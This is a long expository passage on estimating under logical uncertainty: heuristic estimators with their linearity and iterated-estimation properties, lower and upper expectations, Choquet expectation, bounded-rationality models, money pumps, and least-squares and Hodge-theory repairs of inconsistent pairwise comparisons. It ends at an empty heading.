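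Consider the circuit "x AND y", with proofs that it outputs 1 on a quarter of its inputs, never outputs 1 when x = 0, and never outputs 1 when y = 0. The formula in step 4 starts from a base amount and adds one correction if x = 0 and another if y = 0. The only amounts that fit the three proofs are a base of 3/4 and corrections of −1/2 each.

| x, y | Actual output | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
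| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

The four estimates average 1/4, and the two with x = 0 average 0, as do the two with y = 0. So the algorithm is exactly linear and its estimates agree with all three proofs, but it gets every individual input wrong and estimates one probability at −1/4. It could have quickly run the circuit on each input. Neyman does not count this as a fault, because the estimator is meant to take account of the arguments it receives, and none of them included the circuit's output on any single input.

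These estimates can still be informative. Given suitable proofs, the algorithm reproduces a linear regression that Neyman tested on 10,000 random logical formulas, each with ten variables and five clauses. The regression explained 78% of the variation in the fraction of inputs that made a formula true. Its estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because it minimises squared error, and if the true fraction is 0.1, guesses of −0.2 and 0.4 have the same squared error.

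A larger drawback is that step 3 accepts *any* solution. Suppose someone adds a proof that the estimate for x = 0, y = 0 must be at least 0. The algorithm may set that estimate to 0, which makes all four estimates correct. But it may also choose 1, and then the proofs about x = 0 and y = 0 force two other estimates down to −1.

Choosing the centre of the region of possible solutions would be less arbitrary, but it conflicts with another of the six properties because an irrelevant argument can change the estimate. Neyman considers three circuits about which nobody has proved anything, so the central estimate for each is 1/2. He then adds the inequalities that relate any three circuits to the circuit that joins them with AND. These inequalities hold for all circuits and carry no information about these three in particular, but adding them raises the central estimate for each from 1/2 to 14/25.

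### What exact linearity costs

Neyman's linearity condition requires a circuit's estimate to equal the average of the two estimates obtained by fixing one input to 0 and to 1. Applying this to all n inputs in turn, the circuit's estimate must equal the average of 2^n estimates, one for each fully specified input. A circuit with 100 inputs has about 10^30 of these. If a fast estimator got every one of them right, its estimate for the whole circuit would be the exact fraction of inputs that produce a 1, found without checking each input.

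Linearity alone does not force the estimator to get them right, as "x AND y" shows. But suppose every estimate must also lie between 0 and 1. The estimates for the two inputs with x = 0 average 0 and neither can be negative, so both are 0. By the same reasoning for y = 0, the estimate for x = 1, y = 0 is also 0. All four estimates must average 1/4, so the estimate for x = 1, y = 1 is 1. With this bound, the three proofs determine every output exactly.

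Neyman's proof that this is impossible in general uses the same reasoning on a large scale. He takes formulas made of k clauses joined by AND. Each clause joins three variables or their negations by OR, as in "x or not y or z". A single circuit takes as inputs both the values of the variables and the choice of which ones to negate.

1. Whatever values the variables have, seven of the eight ways of placing negations in a clause make that clause true. So the big circuit outputs 1 on a fraction (7/8)^k of its inputs, and this has a short proof.
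2. For each clause there are eight ways to make it false, and whenever a clause is false the whole formula is false. That gives 8k more short proofs.
3. No estimate can be negative, so every input that makes some clause false must have an estimate of 0.
4. No estimate can exceed 1, and the average has to be (7/8)^k, which is the true fraction. So every other input must have an estimate of exactly 1.
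5. Now fix the negations to match a particular formula. By linearity, the estimate is the exact fraction of variable settings that make that formula true.

An estimator that did this quickly could count the solutions of any such formula. Computer scientists think this is intractable, since even deciding whether a formula has any solution is NP-complete. In Neyman's terms, no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs and keep its estimates between 0 and 1 unless P = PP, which would mean a computer could quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

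A fast estimator therefore has to give something up, and Neyman's algorithm gives up the requirement that estimated probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Respect for proofs lets someone correct any one negative estimate by supplying a proof that the true value is not negative, but a circuit with 100 inputs could need about 10^30 such corrections. A single general proof that all probabilities lie between 0 and 1 would not correct them all, because Neyman's condition turns a proof about particular circuits into an argument about those circuits only.

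Negative estimates are a bad basis for decisions. An agent that valued bets by the table for "x AND y" would pay 25 cents to get rid of a ticket worth $1 if the circuit outputs 1 on (0, 0), even though the ticket can never cost its holder anything. The agent loses money in this single trade, whereas exploiting an additivity gap would take a combination of trades.

### Estimates of future estimates

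Linearity and respect for proofs do not rule out enough bad estimators, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a further property that would exclude more of them. Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Their main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the true sum. Because the estimator is linear, each proof changes only one term.

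Before the first proof arrives, what should the estimator expect its next estimate to be? The next estimate will be the digit plus 19 × 4.5 = 85.5, and the digit averages 4.5, so the answer is 90, the same as the current estimate. If the answer were 91, the estimator ought to have moved to 91 already. The general rule, which the 2024 paper calls iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

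Linearity relates estimates of different quantities given the same arguments, while iterated estimation relates estimates of one quantity given different arguments, much as the law of iterated expectations does for ordinary probability. In iterated estimation, the inner estimate is the output of a program that the estimator has not run when it makes the outer estimate.

Error orthogonality is a more demanding rule. It says that the error in an estimate should be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on the same arguments or fewer:

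G((Y − G(Y | Π))·G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π.

If this product were not zero, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X. The condition on Π₂ is needed because someone with more information can predict the errors of someone with less. For example, let Y be the sum of the digits and X the digit for √101, and suppose the two inner estimates use no proofs while the outer one uses a proof that X is 5. The inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, but the outer estimate of Y is 90.5, so the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25.

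Both rules have a loophole. A program could check whether the quantity it is given has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′). It would satisfy iterated estimation without being any better at estimating. The rules are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because every equation they produce refers to the output of a program that nobody has written yet.

### Merging arguments

To avoid these difficulties, the 2024 paper tries replacing the outer estimate with an ordinary average over many similar problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its errors are uncorrelated with X across those problems, which means adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce the average squared error. Suppose each problem is to find 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, and its error,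 2c₁, is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the error is perfectly correlated with c₁, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁.

Linear regression produces accurate estimators automatically. If two arguments each give an estimate, regression finds the best weights for combining them. This requires the covariance between the two estimates, which can be as hard to calculate as the original problem.

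The paper shows this for the expected product of several normal variables with mean 0. For four variables, a classical theorem gives the answer as

σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃,

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second variables. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 such pairings, so a practical argument adds up only some of them.

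Suppose one argument adds the first two terms above and another adds the last two. Adding their results would count the middle term twice. If the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best linear combination gives each argument a weight of 2/3. The weights depend on how many terms the arguments share. Each weight would be 1 if they shared none, and the weights would sum to 1 if the arguments were identical.

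With four variables, the overlap is easy to see. With many variables, an argument can cover an enormous set of pairings compactly by multiplying sums over small groups, and such sets are too large to compare by listing their pairings. Christiano and colleagues prove that finding the size of the overlap is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, the same problem that blocked a bounded linear estimator. In their proof, one set of pairings offers a choice of true or false for each variable, and another offers the seven ways of satisfying each clause. The pairings that belong to both sets correspond to the formula's solutions.

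They conjecture that no fast method can merge such arguments exactly. The arguments can be merged approximately by drawing random pairings from one set and counting how many belong to the other. This takes longer as the sets become more alike, and it can take exponentially long if two enormous sets differ by a single pairing.

The other test case is the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The permanent of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Calculating the permanent of a large matrix is also as hard as counting solutions, but the presumption of independence gives some easy estimates. One uses only the sum of each row, another only the sum of each column, and a third only the sum of all the entries.

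Regression combines these three into an accurate estimator, but the the combined estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries. One example is a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Its permanent is 0, and so are the row and column estimates. The whole-matrix estimate is slightly positive and has a negative weight in the regression, so the combined estimate is about −0.002.

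Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate avoids this problem. For a matrix with no negative entries, the result is never negative when it is defined. The formula also has a sensible justification. The row estimate corrects the whole-matrix estimate by a factor that accounts for the chosen entries coming from different rows, the column estimate supplies a similar factor for columns, and the formula applies both. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the row and column estimates are both 1 and the whole-matrix estimate is 9/8, so the formula gives 8/9, close to the true permanent of 1. But it fails the test of accuracy, because it is not right on average and its errors are correlated with its own value.

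In October 2024 Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to make their principle precise. Besides the obstacles with normal variables and the permanent, accuracy requires choosing which problems to average over, and the choice seemed arbitrary to them. They still thought it plausible that some further property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would single out reasonable estimators, but they had no candidate for that property that they found satisfactory.

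## Lower and upper expectations

A heuristic estimator gives one number for each quantity, and requiring these estimates to be linear can make an estimated probability negative. An agent can instead give each quantity a range, from a lower expectation to an upper one, but then neither end of the range is additive.

### The most pessimistic member of a committee

The agent starts with a set of probability distributions instead of one. The lower expectation of X, L(X), is the least expected value that X has under any distribution in the set. The upper expectation, U(X), is the greatest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a complete set of probabilities. L(X) is then the most pessimistic member's expectation of X. The member most optimistic about X is also the most pessimistic about −X, so U(X) =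 −L(−X).

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. A ticket that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails has a lower expectation of 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 and an upper expectation of 4 × 0.7 = 2.80.

The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations:

1. Every member's expected value for X+Y is their expected value for X plus their expected value for Y, by linearity.
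2. No member values X below L(X) or Y below L(Y).
3. So no member values X+Y below L(X) + L(Y), and L(X+Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

L(X+Y) can differ from L(X) + L(Y) because the member of the set that gives X its lowest expectation may give Y a high one. Each member applies the same weights to X, Y and X+Y, but L(X), L(Y) and L(X+Y) can come from three different members.

The same rule puts bounds on a difference:

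L(X) − U(Y) ≤ L(X−Y) ≤ L(X) − L(Y).

The left side follows from applying the rule to X and −Y and using L(−Y) = −U(Y). The right side follows from writing X as (X−Y) + Y, which gives L(X) ≥ L(X−Y) + L(Y). The additivity gap of a lower expectation is therefore never positive, and its size is at most the width of Y's range, U(Y) − L(Y). The cautious street vendor, who valued everything at its worst case, had the largest possible gap, −80, because ice cream could earn anything from 0 to 80.

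### Two rules for choosing

Suppose X can be anywhere from 0 to 100, and Y is X−1. The agent knows nothing else, so its set contains every distribution for X on that range.

| | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 100 |
| Y | −1 | 99 |
| X−Y | 1 | 1 |

The ranges for X and Y overlap almost entirely, but X is better by 1 whatever happens.

Under the interval dominance rule, the agent prefers X only if L(X) is above U(Y), which means that the lowest estimate of X is above the highest estimate of Y. Here L(X) is 0 and U(Y) is 99, so the agent has no preference. Under the maximality rule, the agent prefers X if L(X−Y) is above 0, which means that every member of the committee prefers X. Here L(X−Y) is 1, so the agent chooses X.

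Interval dominance is a form of separate estimation, and maximality is a form of direct comparison. Suppose a unit of carbon is worth anything from 1 to 10, so that Alice's project is worth 10 to 100 and Bob's is worth 9 to 90. Interval dominance can't rank the projects because these ranges overlap. Maximality picks Alice's because it is worth at least 1 more than Bob's at every possible value of carbon.

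The same thing happens in a less obvious case from Troffaes. A second ticket on the coin pays 4.10 on heads and loses 0.30 on tails, so its expectation ranges from 0.93 to 2.78, while the first ticket's ranges from 1.12 to 2.80. Swapping the second ticket for the first costs 0.10 on heads and gains 0.30 on tails. Even at 70%, the highest probability of heads in the set, the expected gain from swapping is 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02, so the first ticket has the higher expectation under every member of the set.

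If X is preferred to Y under interval dominance, it is also preferred under maximality, because L(X−Y) is at least L(X) − U(Y). *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) judges maximality better founded, but it requires more work. With n options, interval dominance needs 2n expectations and maximality needs n² − n, since L(X−Y) and L(Y−X) are separate calculations. For 20 options, that is 40 expectations versus 380. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance first to discard the clearly bad options. If ten remained, the total would be 40 + 90 = 130.

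The agent also has to keep the whole set of distributions, because the ranges of X and Y alone would allow any difference from −99 to 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns more generally that lower and upper values leave out part of what the agent believes.

### Choquet expectation

An agent can also start from credences that are not additive. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, the standard example, contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A cautious agent might set each credence to the lowest probability consistent with what it knows: 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "blue or yellow".

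Pruss's threshold rule turns such credences into expected values. Mathematicians call the result the Choquet expectation, after Gustave Choquet. If X has possible values x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ and c is the agent's credence, it is

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·c(X > x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·c(X > xₙ₋₁).

A $1 bet on blue is worth 0, a $1 bet on yellow is worth 0, and the two together are worth 67 cents.

The Choquet expectation of X is a weighted average over the states, ordered from the lowest value of X to the highest. Each state's weight is the credence that the true state is that one or a later one, minus the credence that it is a later one. If Y rises and falls together with X, the same order works for Y and X+Y, so all three have the same weights and the usual proof of linearity applies. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow need different orders. The weight of 2/3 falls on yellow when the agent values the bet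 on blue, and on blue when it values the bet on yellow.

A difference X−Y has no gap if it rises and falls with Y, because X is the sum of X−Y and Y. If carbon is worth W, which ranges from 1 to 10, Alice's 10W minus Bob's 9W is W, which rises with 9W. The lower expectations of 10W, 9W and W are 10, 9 and 1, so there is no gap. Bob's 9W minus Alice's 10W is −W, which falls as 10W rises. Its lower expectation is −10, while the separate lower expectations differ by 9 − 10 = −1, so the gap is −9.

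Many people offered bets on Ellsberg's urn prefer red to blue, but prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No probability distribution produces both preferences, because adding yellow to each side cannot change which is more probable. The cautious agent has both, since it values red at 1/3, blue at 0, "blue or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at 1/3. But if it compares the bets directly, the two choices are the same, because the difference in each is a gain of 1 on red and a loss of 1 on blue. The expected value of that difference can be anywhere from −1/3 to 1/3, so by maximality the agent prefers neither bet in either choice.

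### What each theory keeps

Halpern and Pucella collect or prove characterisations of expectation for several kinds of uncertainty. Every rule E in the table is monotone and satisfies E(aX + b) = aE(X) + b for fixed numbers a ≥ 0 and b. These properties and the conditions listed for each kind of uncertainty together identify that kind exactly.

| Source of the expectation | Further conditions on E |
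|---|---|
| One probability distribution | E(X+Y) = E(X) + E(Y), always |
| Lower expectation over a set of distributions | E(X+Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) |
| Choquet expectation from monotone credences | Additive when X and Y rise and fall together |
| Choquet expectation from a belief function | As above, and E(larger of X and Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) − E(smaller of X and Y), with similar inequalities for three or more quantities |
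| Choquet expectation from a possibility measure | Additive when X and Y rise and fall together, and a bet on "A or B" is worth the larger of the bets on A and on B |

A belief function is a set of credences that satisfies the fourth row's inequality for statements, with "larger" replaced by "or" and "smaller" by "and". The cautious credences about the urn are an example. For belief functions, the Choquet expectation equals the lower expectation over all distributions that give each statement at least the probability the belief function gives it.

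The two can differ. In an example from Halpern and Pucella, X is 1, 2 or 3, and the set at first contains only distributions A, B and C.

| Distribution | Probability that X = 1 | Probability that X = 2 | Probability that X = 3 | Expected value of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 21/8 |
| B | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 14/8 |
| C | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 13/8 |
| D | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 11/8 |

The lower expectation of X is 13/8. Adding D leaves the lowest probability of every statement unchanged but reduces the lower expectation to 11/8. The Choquet formula uses only those lowest probabilities, so it gives 11/8 for both sets. An agent that stores only credences can therefore lose information about expected values, which is another reason to follow de Finetti and treat expected values as basic.

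### The committee is logically omniscient

All five theories require expectations to be monotone and the expectation of a constant to equal that constant, properties that are hard to satisfy under logical uncertainty. Every distribution over logically possible states gives a far digit of pi its true value, so the digit's lower and upper expectations are equal, no matter how many such distributions the set contains.

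Defenders of these theories were mostly concerned with missing evidence rather than limited computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who favour a single probability distribution think we lack one only because our computing power and self-knowledge are limited, while people who favour sets think that even an ideal reasoner may lack the evidence to settle on one. Calculation can't reveal how many of the marbles are blue, for example. Infra-Bayesianism generalises sets of distributions for a learning agent whose hypotheses may not include the true distribution. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed it in work on AI alignment, according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*.

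Under maximality, the agent chose X over Y only because it knew that Y was defined as X−1. Suppose instead that Y is the output of a separate program, and the agent has not noticed that Y always equals X−1. To represent this, the committee needs members who give weight to impossible pairs of values, those where Y is not X−1. If the committee includes every distribution over pairs of values, L(X−Y) is −99 and the agent prefers neither option. When the agent notices the relation, it removes every member who gave weight to an impossible pair, and L(X−Y) rises to 1.

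A range has an advantage over a single estimate here. The prime-counting agent, which considered only the counts (4, 4) and (6, 6), had no states left once it learned that X−Y was 1. If it had allowed each count to be 4, 5 or 6 independently, it would have kept (5, 4) and (6, 5), and its ranges would have narrowed to 5–6 for X and 4–5 for Y. Removing members from the set can never widen a range. But an agent that has noticed few relations will have ranges so wide that it seldom prefers one option to another.

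Troffaes describes a milder oversight, in which an agent has not worked out what its own prices imply. Suppose it will pay up to 40 for X and up to 20 for Z, but only up to 50 for both together. It could buy them separately for 60, so a correction called *natural extension* raises the price for both to 60. Without this correction, the agent misses some good deals, but nobody can exploit it. When there are finitely many states, linear programming finds the corrected prices, but it needs a list of the logically possible states.

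### Accepting only what the agent can check

*Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the assumption of logical omniscience. In the standard theory, an agent, Alice, must accept every gamble that can never lose and reject every gamble that is sure to lose. If the payoffs are polynomials in several unknown numbers, deciding whether a gamble can ever lose is NP-hard in general. A computer can efficiently check the narrower condition that a polynomial is a sum of squares. For example, u² − u + 1/4 equals (u − 1/2)², so it is never negative. The paper only requires Alice to accept gambles that pass this test, and to reject sure losses that the test reveals.

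Her lower expectation for X is the highest price at which the test, together with the gambles she already accepts, shows that buying X is acceptable. It is never above the lower expectation of a logically omniscient agent with the same starting judgments, provided those judgments do not lead to a sure loss.

One of their polynomials gives two options to compare, X = 1 + u⁴v² + u²v⁴ and Y = u²v². X is always greater. If u² + v² is at least 1, then X − 1, which equals u²v²(u² + v²), is at least Y. Otherwise u² and v² are both below 1, so Y is below 1, while X is at least 1. But X − Y is not a sum of squares, so Alice's test doesn't detect that X is greater. One member of her committee values X at 35 and Y at 66, so her lower expectation for X − Y is at most −31. Alice therefore does not prefer X to Y, although she knows both formulas.

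That member's valuations are linear and give constants their own value, but they match no probability distribution. Writing them as a weighted average requires negative weights, as with Neyman's estimates for circuits. Monotonicity holds only where the test can confirm it. Benavoli and colleagues also accept that Alice may take a gamble that is sure to lose if she cannot recognise it as one. For example, she could agree to swap X for Y and be certain to lose at least 26/27.

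Alice can also miss simple consequences. If she is sure that u and u² both have an expected value of 1, then u has no variance and must be 1. That means u⁴ must also be 1, but her range for u⁴ runs from 1 to infinity.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, limit how many times an agent can reason by cases. They illustrate this with Hector Levesque's puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. More than 80% of people answer wrongly, mostly by saying that it cannot be determined. The proof requires one split into cases, so an agent can find it at depth 1 but not at depth 0.

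At depth k, the agent may split its information into cases up to k times in succession, dividing the weight of each case between the two new ones. Its belief in a statement is the total weight of the cases in which simple rules prove the statement, and the statement's plausibility is the total weight of the cases in which those rules do not refute it. For an agent with no information, "p or not p" has belief 0 and plausibility 1 at depth 0. After the agent splits on p, the belief rises to 1.

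This gives the agent a range for statements whose truth it has not worked out, including logical truths. A bet on "p or not p" always pays the same amount, but an agent at depth 0 that prices bets by its beliefs will not price it at that amount. Baldi and Hosni prove that beliefs become additive in the limit if the splits eventually settle every statement. They also prove that a computer can check constraints on these beliefs in polynomial time at any fixed depth, if the agent makes the same splits everywhere and uses only statements that occur in the problem.

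They apply the theory to Ellsberg's urn, with green in place of blue. At depth 0, the agent believes "yellow or green" to degree 2/3 but each of those colours alone to degree 0. At depth 1, it considers yellow and not-yellow separately, and may divide the 2/3 equally between them. If it does, it believes each of the three colours to degree 1/3, and its beliefs are additive.

The urn is a less convincing application than the puzzle about Anne. In Anne's puzzle, splitting into cases proves the answer, so the agent gets the same result however it divides the weight between the two cases. In the urn example, the split proves nothing about the proportion of yellow marbles. The agent gets 1/3 only by choosing to divide the weight equally, which Baldi and Hosni say is not its only option. More reasoning has made the agent's beliefs additive without giving it any more evidence about the marbles.

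## Choosing when estimated differences do not add up

An agent with a set of probability distributions can compare options in pairs without forming circular preferences. If every distribution in the set favours X over Y and Y over Z, they all favour X over Z. An agent that treats each comparison as a separate problem may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

### Three comparisons that conflict

A commenter replied to *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* with a short program that answered a challenge to find a simple model in which estimates of X−Y, Y−Z and Z−X do not sum to zero. Each option's true value is 1/2, but the program measures it by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It takes new measurements of both options for each difference, so it measures every option twice. In the commenter's run, the differences summed to −0.424.

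The two measurements of Y have different errors, so they do not cancel, and neither do those of X or Z. The sum contains six independent random numbers, three added and three subtracted, so its mean is 0. Each number has a variance of 1/12, so the sum has a variance of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. A total of −0.424 is therefore unremarkable. In a quarter of runs, all three differences have the same sign, and the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or the reverse.

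However, random error is a weak model of logical uncertainty. The agent in the program could avoid the conflict by remembering its first measurement of each option. It could also average the results of a hundred runs, which would reduce the standard deviation of the sum to 0.07. But averaging doesn't help an agent that repeats the same deterministic calculation, because it gets the same answer every time.

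In one model without chance, the value of each option is the sum of three parts, each of which takes a long calculation. The agent can tell in which part two options differ most, but has time to calculate only that part for each comparison. It treats the other parts as equal, much as Christiano suggested.

| | First part | Second part | Third part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
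| Y | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

X and Y differ most in the second part, where X is ahead by 1, so the agent estimates X−Y at +1. It misses that X is behind by 0.5 in each of the other parts. It also estimates Y−Z at +1 from the third part and Z−X at +1 from the first. The three estimates sum to 3, although the options are equally good, and repeating the comparisons would produce the same estimates.

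### The money pump

If these values are in dollars, a trader can exploit the agent. The agent pays 50 cents to swap Z for Y, which it considers $1 better, then 50 cents to swap Y for X, and another 50 cents to swap X for Z. It now has Z again and is $1.50 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The three estimated differences sum to $3, so a trader who charges nearly the full difference for each swap takes nearly $3 per round.

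The agent can lose money even if its ranking is consistent. Suppose it estimates X−Y at 3, Y−Z at 2 and Z−X at −4. It then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z. But it will pay up to 2 to swap Z for Y and up to 3 to swap Y for X, then accept 4 to swap X back for Z. It loses 1, which is again the sum of the three estimates.

The additivity gap is a sum of this kind in which the third option, N, is to do nothing. If N is worth 0, then Y−N is Y and N−X is −X, so the three estimated differences sum to E[X−Y] + E[Y] − E[X].

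### Whether the agent can refuse to trade

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski uses a money pump to prove that preferences must be transitive, so an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, must rank X at least as high as Z. Demski wanted to derive as many axioms of decision theory as possible from arguments like this, and eventually to relax them for agents with limited computing power. In the game, a bookie offers exchanges and can then test whether statements are true. An agent that the bookie can never exploit must follow its pairwise preferences when choosing from long lists of options, obey the laws of probability (with infinitesimal values allowed) and maximise expected utility. Demski assumes without proof that the agent can compare any two options, reasoning that it has to choose something.

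The proofs require different amounts of logical knowledge. An agent can see that it has lost money in a cycle if it recognises that it is back where it started. But Demski's argument that every tautology has probability 1 has the same limitation as de Finetti's trades, since an agent that has not recognised the tautology sees no sure loss. A logically uncertain agent therefore has a good reason to keep transitivity among options it can identify, but we cannot expect it to satisfy every axiom in Demski's list. Demski left the extension to logical uncertainty for later.

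Demski also had doubts about the money pump, because it makes the agent decide on each offer as if it had forgotten the earlier ones. A real agent might notice what was happening and refuse to trade further. Refusing avoids repeated losses, but it doesn't determine which option the agent should choose. If the agent stops trading when it holds X, it has X only because the trader happened to start with Z.

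The agent needs to revise its estimates. It could discard one and infer it from the other two, but when the estimates of X−Y, Y−Z and Z−X are all +1, which option comes first depends on which estimate it discards. X comes first if it discards Z−X, Y if it discards X−Y, and Z if it discards Y−Z.

### The least-squares repair

A less arbitrary method is to adjust all the estimates, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. The estimates 3, 2 and −4 sum to 1 rather than 0, so the changes must sum to −1. The sum of their squares is smallest when the changes are equal, so the agent subtracts 1/3 from each estimate.

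| | X−Y | Y−Z | Z−X | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| After the repair | 2⅔ | 1⅔ | −4⅓ | 0 |

Like moving to the nearest coherent credences, this repair always reduces the total squared error, here by exactly 1/3. For example, if the true differences are 2, 2 and −4, the total falls from 1 to 2/3. Individual estimates can still get worse. In this example, the estimates of Y−Z and Z−X were right before the repair, and each is now off by 1/3.

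In the commenter's program, making the estimates consistent does not always make them more accurate. The three estimated differences have an expected total squared error of 1/2, which the repair reduces to 1/3. An agent that reuses its first measurement of each option is also consistent, but its expected error is still 1/2. It avoids the conflict by taking three measurements instead of six. Keeping all six and averaging the two for each option would reduce the error to 1/4.

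The agent should change less reliable estimates more, in proportion to their variances if the errors are independent. For example, Alice's and Bob's reports of 40 and 54 and their direct comparison of 5 left an additivity gap of 19. If the comparison uses a third, independent estimate of the worth of carbon, the variances are 225 for Alice's report, 182.25 for Bob's and 2.25 for the comparison.

| | X | Y | X−Y |
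|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 40 | 54 | 5 |
| Equal changes | 46.3 | 47.7 | −1.3 |
| Changes proportional to variance | 50.4 | 45.5 | 4.9 |

The true values are 50 and 45. Equal changes make the estimates consistent but leave Alice and Bob with the wrong project. Changes proportional to variance put almost all of the correction on the two unreliable reports. The corrected estimates match the true values partly by luck, because Alice's and Bob's errors were equal and opposite, but the comparison would have largely determined the choice anyway. The repair therefore depends on how well the agent knows which estimates to trust.

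### Longer lists of options

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, extend this method to any number of options, including lists in which nobody has compared some of the pairs. They look for a score s for each option that minimises

Σ w_ij·(s_j − s_i − Y_ij)², summed over the pairs compared,

where Y_ij is the estimated advantage of option j over option i and w_ij is the weight of that comparison. They work with ratings from many people and set the weight to the number of people who compared the pair. A single agent can use 1 divided by the variance. Ratios, such as judgments that one paper is three times as valuable as another, become differences after taking logarithms, so the method also suits comparisons like those Moss uses.

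If every pair has equal weight and none is missing, an option's score is its average advantage over all the options, counting its advantage over itself as 0. In the example with estimates of 3, 2 and −4, X scores (0 + 3 + 4)/3 = 7/3, Y scores −1/3 and Z scores −2. Jiang and colleagues identify this as the Borda count, a method long used in voting.

The scores capture the consistent part of the estimates and leave a cyclic remainder. These parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to that of the original estimates. That total is 9 + 4 + 16 = 29, with 28⅔ from the consistent part and ⅓ from the remainder. When all three estimates are +1, they consist entirely of the remainder, and the options tie.

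With more than three options, the combinatorial Hodge decomposition also splits the remainder into a local part and a harmonic part. The local part comes from inconsistencies within triangles, which are groups of three options that the agent has compared with one another. The harmonic part comes from longer loops and can exist even if every triangle is consistent. Suppose the agent estimates that A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, C is better than D by 1, and D is better than A by 1, but has not compared A with C or B with D. There are no triangles, yet the differences around the loop sum to 4. If the agent has compared every pair, the harmonic part is zero, because consistency in every triangle then guarantees consistency in every loop.

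The division indicates which parts of a ranking to trust. Jiang and colleagues say that if most of the inconsistency is local, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th options may be meaningless, while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is reliable. They call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

In voting, a cycle need not be a mistake, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. But if an agent is estimating numbers, any cycle must come from error. Not every error produces a cycle. An agent whose only error is to overrate X by 10 in every comparison has no cycles, because the overestimate is added once and subtracted once in any loop through X, and so cancels.

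Finding the scores takes about n³ steps for n options, which makes this repair far easier than checking a large set of credences for coherence. The agent already knows how the differences should be related, so it does not have to search for logical connections.

### How many comparisons to make

An agent can rank 20 options with 19 comparisons instead of comparing all 190 pairs. It can compare each option with the next in a chain, or compare one benchmark option with each of the others. Neither arrangement contains a loop, so the estimates cannot conflict. In the table, σ² is the variance of one comparison, τ² is the variance of one separate estimate, and all errors are independent.

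| Method for 20 options | Estimates | Variance of the difference between two options |
|---|---|---|
| Each option on its own | 20 | 2τ² |
| A chain | 19 | from σ² to 19σ² |
| One benchmark | 19 | σ² or 2σ² |
| Every pair, then least squares | 190 | 0.1σ² |

Separate estimation is the benchmark method with "do nothing" as the benchmark. The agent can often do better by choosing a benchmark that resembles the options, such as a typical carbon project when all the options reduce emissions. More of the errors then cancel in each comparison, so σ² is smaller than τ². This keeps much of the advantage of direct comparison without requiring 190 estimates.

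Comparing every pair appears at least ten times as accurate as using a benchmark, but only because the table assumes independent errors. The agent that calculated one part per comparison made systematic errors, which more comparisons of the same kind might not correct. One of Christiano's commenters suggested starting with rough estimates and refining them only where options turn out to be close, which would also save work.

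### Treating the comparisons as a game

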